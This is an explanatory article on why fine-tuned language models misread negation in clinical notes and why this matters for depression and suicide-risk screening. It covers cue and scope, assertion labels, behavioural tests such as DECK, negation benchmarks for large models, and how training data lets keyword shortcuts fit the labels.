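# Why fine-tuned language models miss negation in clinical text, and what this means for symptom screening

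## Negation in clinical text and how a symptom classifier reads it

A psychiatric note might contain the line "Patient reports low mood, denies suicidal ideation." The clinician has recorded one symptom the patient has and one the patient, when asked, said they did not have. A program that labels notes by symptom should label this one "low mood" but not "suicidal ideation". Some language models fine-tuned to recognise symptoms apply both labels.

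Symptom classifiers exist because clinicians record much of what they know about a patient in typed sentences, which are hard to count in a database. A hospital might use one to screen for patients who need a closer look for depression or suicide risk. The usual tool is an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, a neural network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). Its developers first train it on large amounts of general text. A research team then fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on labelled examples of a single task.

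Clinical notes contain many negative findings because clinicians write down what they looked for and did not find. In *ConText*, Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007) had a physician mark every mention of 55 clinical conditions in 90 emergency department reports, and 773 of the 1,620 mentions were negated. The share depends heavily on the kind of text and on what is counted. In *The BioScope corpus*, Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008) found a negation in only 13.55% of the sentences in a set of radiology reports.

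### Cue and scope

A negation cue is the word or phrase that negates, and its scope is the text it applies to. In the example, the cue is "denies", and its scope includes "suicidal ideation" but not "low mood", which comes earlier. Vincze and colleagues told their annotators to mark the shortest possible cue and the longest scope that the grammar allows. Under their rules, the scope of a verb usually runs from the verb to the end of the clause, while the scope of "without" covers only the noun phrase after it. Some cues negate the text before them. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* gives the example "was ruled out".

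Clinical text uses few negation cues and repeats them often. *Negated bio-events* cites a count over 40 medical documents in which "no" made up 49% of negations, "denies" or "denied" 21%, "not" 13% and "without" 10%. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) class "denies" with "lack" and "refuse" as a word that is negative by its meaning, unlike "no" and "not", which are grammatical operators. In a clinical note, "denies" is shorthand for "said no when asked", whereas in a newspaper it often hints that the accusation may be true.

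People find the scope of a negation harder to mark than its cue. When Vincze and colleagues compared two annotators on the radiology reports, the agreement score was 90.7 out of 100 for negation cues and 76.3 for the exact scope. The scope is sometimes ambiguous. "No primary impairment" of a bodily function can mean that there is no impairment, or that there is one and it is not primary.

Rule systems use fixed conventions to decide which words a negation covers. NegEx, an early algorithm built on lists of cues, applies each cue to the five words on either side of it. ConText, its successor, extends the scope to the end of the sentence unless a word such as "but" ends it earlier, as in "She denies headache but complains of dizziness." The ConText rule fails if the example line is reordered to "Patient denies suicidal ideation, reports low mood". Chapman and colleagues do not include "reports"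 among the words that end a negation, so the rule would mark the low mood as absent too.

### The hard forms

Lists put several findings under one negation cue. In "no fever, cough or chills", the word "no" also applies to "chills", although two other symptoms separate them. In *Assertion Detection in Clinical Notes*, van Aken, Trajanovska and colleagues (2021) examined the errors of an encoder they had trained to judge whether a marked finding is present. Lists accounted for 8% of the errors, and cues more than a few words away from the finding accounted for roughly 20%.

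Templates don't use sentence grammar. In "suicidal behavior: denied", the cue follows the finding, and only a colon connects them. Other notes use signs, such as "metastasis (−)". *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* describes how these signs disrupt NegBio, a rule-based system that relies on parsing each sentence. NegBio also missed the "No" in a numbered line that began "1.No obvious acute infarct", because there was no space between the numeral and the word.

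Implied negation has no cue. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, give the examples of "normal chest x-ray scan", which rules out an abnormality without a negative word, and the acronym NAD, for "no abnormality detected". The annotation rules in *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* include a less direct case, which no list of cues will catch. If a daughter says that her father has a good appetite and has kept his weight, the annotator should record weight loss as absent.

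Pseudo-negation is a negative word or phrase that doesn't negate the finding. "No increase in pain", for example, implies that the patient already has pain. *KneeTex*, a system for knee scan reports, needs an exception for "no further" because "no further cartilage defect" implies an existing defect. "Cannot be excluded" contains a negative word but leaves the finding possible. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) counts negations by matching a list of cues, and warns that these counts are coarse because they ignore scope.

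Double negation does not reliably cancel out. A patient who "does not deny" suicidal thoughts has probably admitted to them, though the clinician may only mean that the patient gave no answer. Chapman and colleagues mention that even humans find the phrase "no vomiting without having the cough" difficult. It means that the patient does vomit, but only when coughing.

For depression the most awkward form is negation that expresses a symptom, as in "I can't sleep". The PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire that patients fill in themselves, suggests how common this must be. Its nine items ask about:

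- loss of interest
- low mood
- sleep
- energy
- appetite
- feeling bad about oneself
- concentration
- slowed or restless movement
- thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm

The patient scores each item from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day) for the past two weeks, so totals range from 0 to 27. Several items concern a loss, which people tend to describe with a negative.

Novikova and Shkaruta (2022), in *DECK*, wrote test sentences based on these items. Their sentences for symptoms that are present include "I don't feel like doing anything at all" and "I don't want to get out of bed". For the ninth item, their sentences for absence include "I never think about killing myself". A rule that "not" and "never" always lower the score would therefore fail on depression, because the correct reading depends on what the negation applies to and which symptom is in question.

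### Denied, past, uncertain and not mentioned

Assertion status describes whether a finding mentioned in a text is present, absent, possible, past, hypothetical, or about someone else. *Assertion Detection in Clinical Natural Language Processing using Large Language Models* (Ji, 2024) splits it into certainty, time and the person concerned, which can vary independently. For example, "Mother attempted suicide in 1998" is certain, past and not about the patient.

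Labelling schemes draw different distinctions. The best-known scheme comes from the 2010 i2b2 challenge, a shared task on hospital notes. Kim, Riloff and Meystre (2011), in *Improving Classification of Medical Assertions in Clinical Notes*, list its six labels with their shares of the training data: present (67.3%), absent (21.2%), hypothetical (5.4%), possible (4.5%), conditional (0.9%) and not associated with the patient (0.8%). The i2b2 scheme has no label for past conditions, but ConText has one for conditions that began at least 14 days before the visit. That cut-off is more suitable for a chest infection in an emergency department than for a suicide attempt.

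Uncertain findings can be hard to separate from both present and absent ones. The assertion classifier in *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test set built on hospital records, made 20 errors on a sample of 189 mentions. In 11 of them, a word such as "likely" appeared near the finding, and the classifier labeled the finding "possible" although physicians judged it present.

A note that doesn't mention suicide may mean only that nobody asked about it, whereas a denial is evidence that someone did. The report labeller in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) keeps "not mentioned" separate from both negated and uncertain findings. When sentences in a report contradict each other, it ranks affirmation above uncertainty and uncertainty above negation. A completed PHQ-9 avoids the ambiguity of a missing mention, since a zero on the ninth item is always a denial.

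A yes-or-no symptom label records both denial and silence as "no", and can record a past episode as either "yes" or "no". In *Before the Labels*, Garg, Rao and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in ScAN, a set of 12,759 hospital notes hand-labelled for suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts. Annotators could label an act "unsure" if its intent was unclear, but the companion modelling system merges that label with "negative". Among passages labelled as showing present suicidal thoughts, 27.8% contained a marker of the past, such as a reference to the patient's history. Garg and colleagues expect models trained on these labels to flag old episodes as current, but they did not train a model to test this.

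### From a sentence to a probability

A symptom classifier is a model trained to predict whether a text shows a symptom or condition, with no separate label for negation. The classifier processes the example line in five steps.

1. A tokeniser cuts the line into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a special marker at the start. Common words such as "patient" stay whole, while a rarer one such as "ideation" may split into pieces. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, 768 numbers long in the standard BERT.

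2. Attention mixes the vectors. In each layer (the standard BERT has twelve) every token *i* gets a weight for every token *j*:

   *a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*)

Here *q* and *k* are vectors that the model computes from the tokens, and *d* is the number of entries in each. The model then updates the token's vector with information from all tokens, in proportion to these weights. The vector for "ideation" can come to represent denied ideation if the weight on "denies" is large, but it stays close to plain "ideation" if that weight is small.

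3. The model pools the result into one vector *h* for the whole text, usually the final vector of the start marker. A classifier for several symptoms normally computes all its outputs from this one vector, so *h* has to carry both "mood low" and "ideation absent".

4. A last layer computes a score *z* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and turns it into a probability: *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Novikova and Shkaruta, who fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT to detect depression, used a two-class version of this probability as the model's confidence.

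5. The program compares *p* with a threshold, often 0.5, and flags the text if *p* is higher.

A classifier can respond to a negation cue and still flag the wrong patient, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that "Patient reports low mood, suicidal ideation" gets a score of 3.0, which is a probability of 0.95. Adding "denies" lowers the score to 1.4, a probability of 0.80, so the program still flags the patient. The cue would have to lower the score by more than 3 points to bring the probability below the threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would clear this patient, but it would also miss every real case with a probability of 0.85.

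Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, which is −log *p* for texts labeled "yes" and −log(1 − *p*) for the rest, where *p* is the probability the model gives to "yes". The only label used in the loss is the one for the whole text. If nearly every training text that contains "suicidal" is labeled "yes", a model can reach a low loss without using the word "denies".

### Counting the errors

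Precision (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged cases that are real. Recall (sensitivity) is the share of real cases that the system flags. The table gives invented counts for a suicidal ideation classifier run on 1,000 notes.

| | Ideation present | Ideation denied | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 60 | 5 | 110 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 40 | 845 | 890 |

Recall is 45/50, or 0.90, with five missed cases. Precision is 45/110, or 0.41, because 65 of the flags are false alarms. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), is 0.56. Accuracy, the share of notes that the classifier gets right, is 93%, which is misleading because the classifier flags most denials.

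Removing the 100 denials from the test set, without changing the classifier, raises precision to 45/50 and F1 to 0.90. A symptom classifier's published F1 therefore gives little information about how well it handles negation unless the paper also reports how many denials the test set contained.

### Symptom classifiers and assertion classifiers

An assertion classifier only labels the status of a symptom that a person or another program has already found in the text. It can use the same encoder. Van Aken and colleagues put a marker on each side of the finding, passed the whole sentence to the model and trained it to choose between present, possible and absent. The model would process the example line twice, once with "low mood" marked and once with "suicidal ideation" marked. The Hugging Face page for their released model, *clinical assertion negation bert*, shows a sentence in which a patient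 "now denies any shortness of breath". With "shortness of breath" marked, the model outputs "absent" with a probability of 0.984.

The best encoder that van Aken and colleagues tested reached an F1 of 0.972 for absent findings and 0.786 for possible ones in the i2b2 discharge summaries. On text unlike its training data, its F1 for absent findings fell to 0.892 on physician letters and 0.845 on scientific publications.

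Training on i2b2 gives no reason to conclude that encoders can handle negation in general, or that a symptom classifier built on one will. About a fifth of the i2b2 training examples are labelled "absent", and a model that ignored negation cues would get nearly all of those wrong, so training strongly favours using the cues. The same is true of a symptom classifier only if its training texts happen to include correctly labelled denials. The classifier also works on a whole note or social media post, which contains many findings and no marker to show which one matters.

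Precision and recall for negation detection are not comparable with those for symptom screening, because a true positive in the first is a correctly detected negation and in the second is a patient correctly flagged as having the symptom. ConText, a rule-based negation detector, correctly marked 750 negated conditions, missed 23 and wrongly marked 23 others, so its precision and recall were both 750/773, or 97.0%. A missed negation lowers ConText's recall, but in a symptom classifier it produces a false alarm, which lowers precision.

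A symptom classifier that fails on "denies suicidal ideation" may still have an encoder that can use the negation cue. Van Aken and colleagues trained a plain BERT, with no medical pre-training, to identify absent findings, and it scored 0.943 on them.

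## Controlled tests on negated symptom statements

The most direct way to test whether a fine-tuned classifier uses a word such as "denies" is to make a specific edit to a text and check whether the output changes as it should. Software engineers call this behavioural testing. The tester doesn't need access to the model's weights or training data. Labelled texts are often unnecessary too, because the tester only needs to know in which direction the output should change.

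Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought the method to language models with a tool called CheckList, which has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. A sentiment classifier should not call "The food is not poor" negative.
- An invariance test makes an edit that should not matter, such as swapping one city's name for another.
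- A directional test makes an edit that should push the output one way. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make the sentiment more positive. The model fails only if its score moves the wrong way by more than 0.1.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, which had scored 92.7% and 94.8% accuracy on ordinary tests. On simple negations of a negative word, BERT failed 13.2% of the time and RoBERTa 2.6%. The failure rates rose to 74.0% and 30.2% when a neutral phrase separated the negation from the negated word, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." Commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed this test at least 98% of the time.

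Some of the failures had little to do with negation. BERT failed on 98.4% of negated neutral sentences, such as "This aircraft is not private", but it also failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences without negation, because its training data had no neutral label. A failure on a negated sentence is hard to interpret without a matching sentence that lacks the negation.

### The DECK tests for depression

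Novikova and Shkaruta adapted CheckList to depression in 2022. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT as depression classifiers, with "depressed" and "not depressed" as the only labels, on three datasets:

- 23,454 tweets, about half of them by users who had posted that they had a diagnosis of depression
- 546 tweets that mention a disease, half of them about depression
- 189 clinical interviews from a collection called DAIC-WoZ, cut into single utterances, with a depression label based on the speaker's PHQ-9 score

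DECK has 23 tests. Two swap "he" and "she", and every model passed them at least 94% of the time. Four exchange first-person and third-person pronouns, since heavy use of "I" is a known marker of depression. The other 17 are directional tests, which add a sentence about one PHQ-9 symptom to the end of an existing text. Nine describe the symptom as present and eight as absent. A model fails if its confidence that the writer is depressed falls by more than 0.1 after a sentence such as "I feel tired all the time", or rises by more than 0.1 after one such as "I feel rested and full of energy".

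The sentences indicating suicidal thoughts were "I want to kill myself" and "I wish I were dead". The sentences indicating their absence were "I never think about hurting myself", "I never think about killing myself" and "My family is happy I am alive". The table gives the share of texts on which each model passed. Novikova and Shkaruta tested only RoBERTa on the interviews, because BERT and ALBERT did no better than chance on the unedited versions.

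| Model | Training data | Suicidal thoughts present | Suicidal thoughts absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Self-reported diagnosis tweets | 37.2% | 46.6% |
| BERT | Disease tweets | 77.2% | 64.9% |
| ALBERT | Self-reported diagnosis tweets | 60.9% | 64.1% |
| ALBERT | Disease tweets | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| RoBERTa | Self-reported diagnosis tweets | 73.0% | 66.1% |
| RoBERTa | Disease tweets | 77.2% | 61.4% |
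| RoBERTa | Interviews | 78.1% | 66.8% |

Adding a statement that the writer is not suicidal noticeably increased RoBERTa's confidence in depression in 33% to 39% of texts. For BERT trained on the diagnosis tweets, this happened in more than half.

Novikova and Shkaruta also averaged the pass rates by type of symptom, combining the tests for presence and absence. All three models had their lowest average on suicidal thoughts.

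| Symptom type | ALBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (such as low mood, poor concentration) | 66.5% | 67.4% | 75.7% |
| Somatic (such as poor sleep, low energy) | 69.6% | 68.8% | 72.2% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 65.9% | 56.5% | 70.4% |

These gaps are less reliable than they look. ALBERT's mean for suicidal thoughts is within a point of its mean for cognitive symptoms. BERT's mean for suicidal thoughts is low only because of the model trained on the diagnosis tweets, which did badly even on "I want to kill myself". Only two of the 17 tests concern suicide, so one odd result can change the mean a lot.

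### What a pass means

A classifier that ignored the added sentence would pass all 17 directional tests, because its confidence would not change. The pass rates are therefore a generous measure of how well the models handle denial. The failures are more informative, because a model fails only when the added sentence moves its confidence in the wrong direction.

The interview-trained RoBERTa shows how easy the rule can be to pass. It passed five of the eight tests for absence more than 99.9% of the time. Yet on the unedited interviews its AUC was 51%, where guessing scores 50%, and its accuracy was 68.4%, below the 70.2% it would have scored by labelling every utterance "not depressed". Its published scores imply a recall of about 8%. If a model hardly ever detects depression, its confidence that someone is depressed will rarely rise when they add "I love doing all my activities!" The model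 did respond to the sentences about suicide, and its score of 66.8% there may reflect the vocabulary, but this is weak evidence about a working screening tool.

Single utterances are probably a large part of the problem, since "yeah, I guess" carries little information about the speaker's mood. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, got a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.723 on an extended version of the same interviews. They combined text features with scores from a large language model and never tested on a person whose interview was in the training data. So the interviews contain a usable signal, and DECK's interview model missed most of it.

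The test set of disease tweets contains only 57 texts, so RoBERTa's 61.4% is 35 passes, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. RoBERTa also passed on 41 of the 57 texts in each of the eight tests that added a single sentence. One of these tests added "I don't feel like doing anything at all" and another added "I love doing all my activities!" Identical scores on sentences with opposite meanings suggest that the result depended more on the original tweet than on the added sentence.

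DECK also doesn't isolate negation. "My family is happy I am alive" has no negation cue, but Novikova and Shkaruta give a single pass rate for all three sentences in that test. Several other tests for the absence of symptoms contain no negation, and the models failed those too. The BERT trained on diagnosis tweets passed only 37.5% of the time with "I feel rested and full of energy", compared with 46.6% on the suicide denials, so misreading negation can't fully explain its failures.

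A minimal pair would separate the two. The tester would add "I think about killing myself" to one copy of a text and "I never think about killing myself" to another, then compare the outputs. A model that ignored "never" or the whole sentence would give both copies nearly the same score, so a model could pass only by using the negation. DECK's nearest equivalent uses "I want to kill myself" and "I never think about killing myself" in separate tests.

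The failure rate also differs from the false-alarm rate, because the test measures the change in the model's confidence. If confidence rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the model fails the test but still doesn't flag the text, while a model whose confidence stays at 0.90 after a denial passes and still flags it.

The expectation that confidence should never rise is also debatable. DECK's classifiers predict depression, not suicidal thoughts, and a person who tweets "I never think about killing myself" without being asked might be more likely to be depressed than someone who tweets about football. This objection is much weaker for clinical notes, where a denial usually answers a routine question.

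### Retraining on the failed tests

Novikova and Shkaruta then tried to use DECK to improve the models. For each model, they selected the directional tests with below-average pass rates, which included the suicide-denial test for all three RoBERTa models. They added the sentences from these tests to texts in the training data, fine-tuned the model again, and tested it on the datasets it had not been trained on.

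F1 rose in all 14 combinations of model, training data and test data, and 12 of the gains were statistically significant. The gains ranged from about 1 point to 53.9 points. The largest was for the interview-trained RoBERTa, whose F1 on the diagnosis tweets rose from 11.8% to 65.7%.

F1 is a poor measure of improvement here because a program that flags everything can score well on it. The diagnosis test set has 1,303 depressed tweets and 1,173 others. Flagging all of them gives a recall of 1 and an F1 of

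2 × 1,303 / (2 × 1,303 + 1,173) = 68.96%.

The retrained RoBERTa that started from the disease tweets got exactly this score. On the interviews it scored 45.89%, which is also what flagging every utterance gives, so it had almost certainly learned to call everything depressed. None of the ten retrained scores on these two test sets is higher than flagging everything would give. The four scores on the small disease-tweet set do seem to be higher, and the best is 80.0%.

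Some of the baseline scores are also uncertain. Novikova and Shkaruta report two F1 scores for the same BERT model on the interviews before retraining, 36.6% in one table and 14.2% in another. The retrained model scored 41.1%, so the gain was either 4.5 or 26.9 points.

The paper reports only this general F1 for the retrained models, not their DECK pass rates, so it is unknown whether they got better at reading denials. A classifier that flags every text also flags every denial, so retraining probably increased false alarms on denials for at least one of these models.

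### Negation benchmarks for general language models

More tests of negation have been done outside medicine, mostly on large language models prompted without fine-tuning on the task. In 2023, Truong and colleagues tested several such models on six benchmarks. In one, the models completed statements such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", and the researchers counted how often they chose a word that would be correct without the negation, such as "painkiller". Larger versions of GPT-Neo, an open model, made this mistake more often than smaller ones. Putting the affirmative statement before the negated one made the models much worse, because they tended to repeat the word they had just seen.

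Truong and colleagues also tested whether models could tell synonyms from antonyms. The prompted GPT-Neo models scored about 50%, the same as guessing, while earlier researchers had reached 92.5% with a BERT fine-tuned on that task. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, only models with instruction tuning (further training to follow written instructions) did better than chance. Both results fit the pattern for assertion classifiers, where training on the distinction itself matters more than model size.

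Newer models still make errors on minimal pairs. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt without "not". For each prompt, they compared the model's scores for two possible next words, one correct with the negation and the other correct without it. Six open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, scored the correct word higher on 92% to 97% of the plain prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones.

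However, adding "not" made the correct word more likely relative to the wrong one in at least 95% of the pairs. The change was just too small to put the correct word ahead. A symptom classifier makes the same kind of error when "denies" lowers its output but leaves it above the threshold. DECK would have counted that drop as a pass. The test by Zhou and colleagues is also limited, because a forced choice shows which of two words a model rates as more likely, not what it would write in a full answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation? (2026)* applies the same paired design to a much larger set of 105,048 pairs.

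The form of a negation can matter as much as its presence. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models short premises, such as "Savir must be at the party", and asked yes-or-no questions about what follows from them. In one comparison, they changed only the form of the negation in the question, using either a prefix ("Is it incorrect that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?") or a separate word ("Is it not correct that…?"). They scored both forms by the same literal meaning, so the correct answer to both example questions is "no".

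The models averaged 52.3% on the prefix form and 33.6% on the "not" form, and 25 of the 29 did better with the prefix. Some of the strongest models had the largest gaps:

| Model | Prefix ("incorrect", "invalid") | "Not" ("not correct", "not valid") |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66.6% | 26.3% |

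A score of 14% on a yes-or-no question is far worse than guessing, so the model must be getting it wrong systematically. It may overlook "not", or it may read the question as an English speaker often would. Most people asked "Is it not correct that he'll be there?" would answer "yes" if they thought he would be. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 23.5% of the prefix questions and 84.5% of the "not" questions, which is consistent with either explanation. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and treat the prefix form as the unambiguous control.

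The results also call for caution because Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever the model allowed it, and many of the smaller models favoured "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. The word "not" didn't always lower accuracy either. Models scored 56.5% on "Is it not probable that…?", about the same as with a prefix. The 18.7-point gap is good evidence that a test of negation should include more than one wording, but poor evidence that models will misread "no suicidal ideation" in a clinical note, which is a statement rather than a question inviting agreement.

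The nearest recent equivalent to a symptom classifier is a small sentiment model. In *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, Karanam and Bhargav (2026) edited about 200 short reviews and ran them through DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT fine-tuned on film reviews. When they changed synonyms, spelling or word order, the model correctly kept its answer on at least 96.5% of the texts. When they inserted a negation, it changed its answer on only 28.5% of the texts.

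That figure is hard to rely on because the program that inserted "not" often produced nonsense. One edited sentence was "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence", which has no clear right answer. Karanam and Bhargav list this among the model's errors, even though the label switched from negative to positive, which was the change they were testing for.

### Recent tests on clinical and mental-health text

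Few controlled tests from 2025 or 2026 use clinical or mental-health text, and the two described here evaluate prompted models. Neither tests a fine-tuned symptom classifier on minimal pairs, where one sentence affirms a symptom and the other denies it. DECK, despite its faults, is still the closest to such a test.

*CXR-ContraBench (2026)* tests models that take both an image and text. The model sees a chest X-ray and answers a question about a finding that is present by choosing between options, one of which negates the finding. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, answered only 31.5% of these questions correctly on one set of X-rays, and Qwen2.5-VL, a general model, answered 30.2%. MedGemma chose the negated option in 270 of its 279 errors. Reporting a present finding as absent is the opposite of the error in DECK, and in screening it would be a missed case. But the model might have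 misread the image rather than the words, so the result is only indirect evidence about clinical notes.

In *EviDial*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of depression interviews, the most relevant material in any of these newer tests. They asked large language models to judge whether a transcript's evidence about a symptom was absent, partial, conflicting or sufficient. If the evidence was sufficient, the models also had to judge whether it pointed to the symptom being present or absent. The researchers then edited transcripts in ways that should lead to a particular answer. One edit inserted a denial, which should lead the model to find sufficient evidence that the symptom is absent. Another added a weak denial to a transcript that already contained good evidence of the symptom, which should leave the answer unchanged.

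On these two edits together, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the expected answer for 10 of 35 transcripts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 1 of 35. Across all edit types, human annotators recovered the intended answer 80% to 92% of the time, while individual models did so 4% to 28% of the time.

The counts are very small, and technical failures account for some of the errors. Among valid responses to the inserted denials, Gemini was right on 10 of 16 and Claude on 0 of 5. Qwen had no usable responses to these denials.

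The scoring is also strict. Under the rules of Xu and colleagues, one statement can establish that a symptom is present, but a denial establishes that it is absent only if it covers every component of the symptom. A patient who denies trouble falling asleep, for example, may still wake at four in the morning. A model that answers "partial evidence" after a denial therefore fails the test, even if it has not mistaken the denial for a report of the symptom.

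Xu and colleagues also inserted contradictions, so that a transcript both affirmed and denied a symptom. The expected answer was "conflicting", but in 10 of 12 valid responses Gemini answered that the symptom was absent. In a suicide screen this would be the more dangerous mistake, since a patient who admits to suicidal thoughts and denies them later in the interview would not be flagged.

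## What the training data teach a model about negation

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights until its outputs fit the training labels. If a rule that ignores negation already fits nearly all the labels, fine-tuning can produce a model that has very low training error but misreads every denial.

### The keyword shortcut

In an invented training set of 1,000 sentences, 100 mention suicide. The writer affirms suicidal thoughts in 95 of these and denies them in the other 5. A rule that flags every sentence containing "suicid" labels 995 sentences correctly (99.5% accuracy) but gets every denial wrong. Its precision is 95%, its recall 100% and its F1 0.97. A test set from the same source would give about the same scores, so the problem could easily go unnoticed.

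The loss tells the same story. A model that has learned nothing except how common the label is gives every sentence a probability of 0.095, for an average loss of 0.314. A model that has learned only the keyword gives 0.95 to sentences that contain it and 0 to the rest, so its average loss is

(95 × −ln 0.95 + 5 × −ln 0.05) / 1,000 ≈ 0.020.

The keyword alone removes about 94% of the loss. Reading the denials correctly could remove only the last 6%.

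The five denials still have some influence on training. Each text pushes the model's score up or down by the gap between the predicted probability and the label, which is 0.95 for a denial here and 0.05 for an affirmed sentence. The five pushes add up on one cue if every denial uses "denies", but are spread across five cues if the denials use "denies", "no", "never", "without" and "not". An encoder with a hundred million weights can also fit five sentences by memorising something incidental, such as a drug name or a date, so it can reach 100% training accuracy without learning a general rule about negation.

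Psychiatric records contain far more denials than the invented set. To test a rule-based negation detector, Gkotsis, Velupillai and colleagues (2016), in *Don't Let Notes Be Misunderstood*, collected every sentence with a word beginning "suicid" from 5,000 random records at a mental-health trust in South London. Of the 6,066 sentences, 3,125 (51.5%) were negated. The keyword rule would flag all 6,066, so its recall would stay at 100%, but its precision would fall from 95% on the invented set to 48.5%.

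The 51.5% figure includes only grammatical negation. Gkotsis and colleagues told their annotators to ignore clinical interpretation, so "low risk of suicide based on current mental state" counted as affirmed because it has no negation cue. Mentions of a relative's or friend's suicide could also count as affirmed. The share of sentences that don't describe a suicidal patient is therefore probably higher than 51.5%. The count looks reliable, since a second annotator agreed with the first on 97.9% of a sample of 1,244 sentences.

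The keyword would not help a model fine-tuned on the London sentences predict negation, because every sentence contains it. Always answering "negated" would be right only 51.5% of the time, and almost all improvement beyond that would have to come from the negation cues. The same encoder could therefore learn to rely on "denies" when fine-tuned on the London sentences, even if it would learn to ignore the word when fine-tuned on the invented set.

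### Why "not" cannot have a fixed weight

An obvious fix is to count "not" as evidence against a symptom. Suppose a classifier for suicidal thoughts scores each sentence by starting with *b* and adding *L* if the sentence contains "live", *D* if it contains "die" and *N* if it contains "do not". The words "want to" appear in all four sentences below, so *b* includes their contribution. The classifier flags a sentence if its score is above zero, which corresponds to a probability above 0.5.

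| Sentence | Should be flagged? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| I want to live | No | *b* + *L* < 0 |
| I do not want to live | Yes | *b* + *L* + *N* > 0 |
| I want to die | Yes | *b* + *D* > 0 |
| I do not want to die | No | *b* + *D* + *N* < 0 |

The first two conditions require *N* to be positive, because adding *N* must raise a score from below zero to above zero, but the last two require it to be negative. No number is both, so no set of weights gets all four sentences right. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because it has the same effect as changing *b*.

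Such a classifier can get at most three of the four sentences right. With *b* = 0, *L* = −1, *D* = 1 and *N* = 2, the scores from top to bottom are −1, 1, 1 and 3. The only error is "I do not want to die", which gets the highest score. With *N* = −2 instead, the only error is "I do not want to live", which is a missed case.

The sentences common in a classifier's training data determine which error it makes. People often describe depression with negatives, so a positive weight for negation would fit many depression datasets better. This might help explain why the models in the DECK tests often predicted depression with higher confidence after a denial, although those tests did not isolate the cause.

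The classifier needs a term that applies when "do not" and "die" occur together. Let *b* = −1, *L* = 0, *D* = 2 and *N* = 2, and let the new term be −4. The scores become −1, 1, 1 and −1, all correct. Counting pairs of neighbouring words would not be enough, because "not want" occurs in both negated sentences. Counting the whole phrase "not want to die" would work here but would fail on "I no longer want to die".

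A transformer can represent this kind of interaction. Attention lets the vector for "die" take in information from "not", and later layers can respond to the combination differently from either word alone. But the model learns to do this only if the training data require it. If the data contain the first three sentences but not the fourth, the denial, the simple weights −1, 1 and 2 already fit them perfectly.

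### How rarely negation matters in standard training sets

*An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) examines how often popular training sets contain examples that require a model to use negation. It covers eight datasets for six tasks, including question answering and sentiment analysis. In seven of the datasets, the paper's automatic cue detector found negation in 0.8% to 16% of sentences, compared with 22.6% to 29.9% in general English. The eighth, with only 804 sentences, had negation in 26.2%.

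Hossain and colleagues then checked negations by hand, calling one important if removing it would change the correct answer. For example, one film review calls it exhausting to be immersed in "unrelenting wretchedness". The "un-" is unimportant because the review is negative either way. In two of the datasets, none of the negations they examined were important. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa on each dataset and scored it separately on important and unimportant negations. The table gives the macro-F1 scores for the four datasets that have both kinds.

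| Dataset | Task | Sentences with negation | Unimportant negations | RoBERTa, unimportant | RoBERTa, important |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice questions | 14.5% | 45.1% | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 16.0% | 63.0% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 8.1% | 97.4% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| QNLI | Whether a text answers a question | 8.7% | 97.7% | 0.92 | 0.67 |

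Multiplying the two percentages gives a rough idea of the pressure to learn negation. An important negation occurs in about 2 of every 1,000 sentences in QQP and QNLI, fewer than the 5 denials in the invented set, and in about 60 of every 1,000 in SST-2.

RoBERTa scored 0.93 on SST-2 reviews with a negation and 0.94 on those without. On QNLI, the scores were 0.91 and 0.93. Unimportant negations, which a model can safely ignore, kept the averages high, so simply comparing texts with and without negation would have hidden most of the problem.

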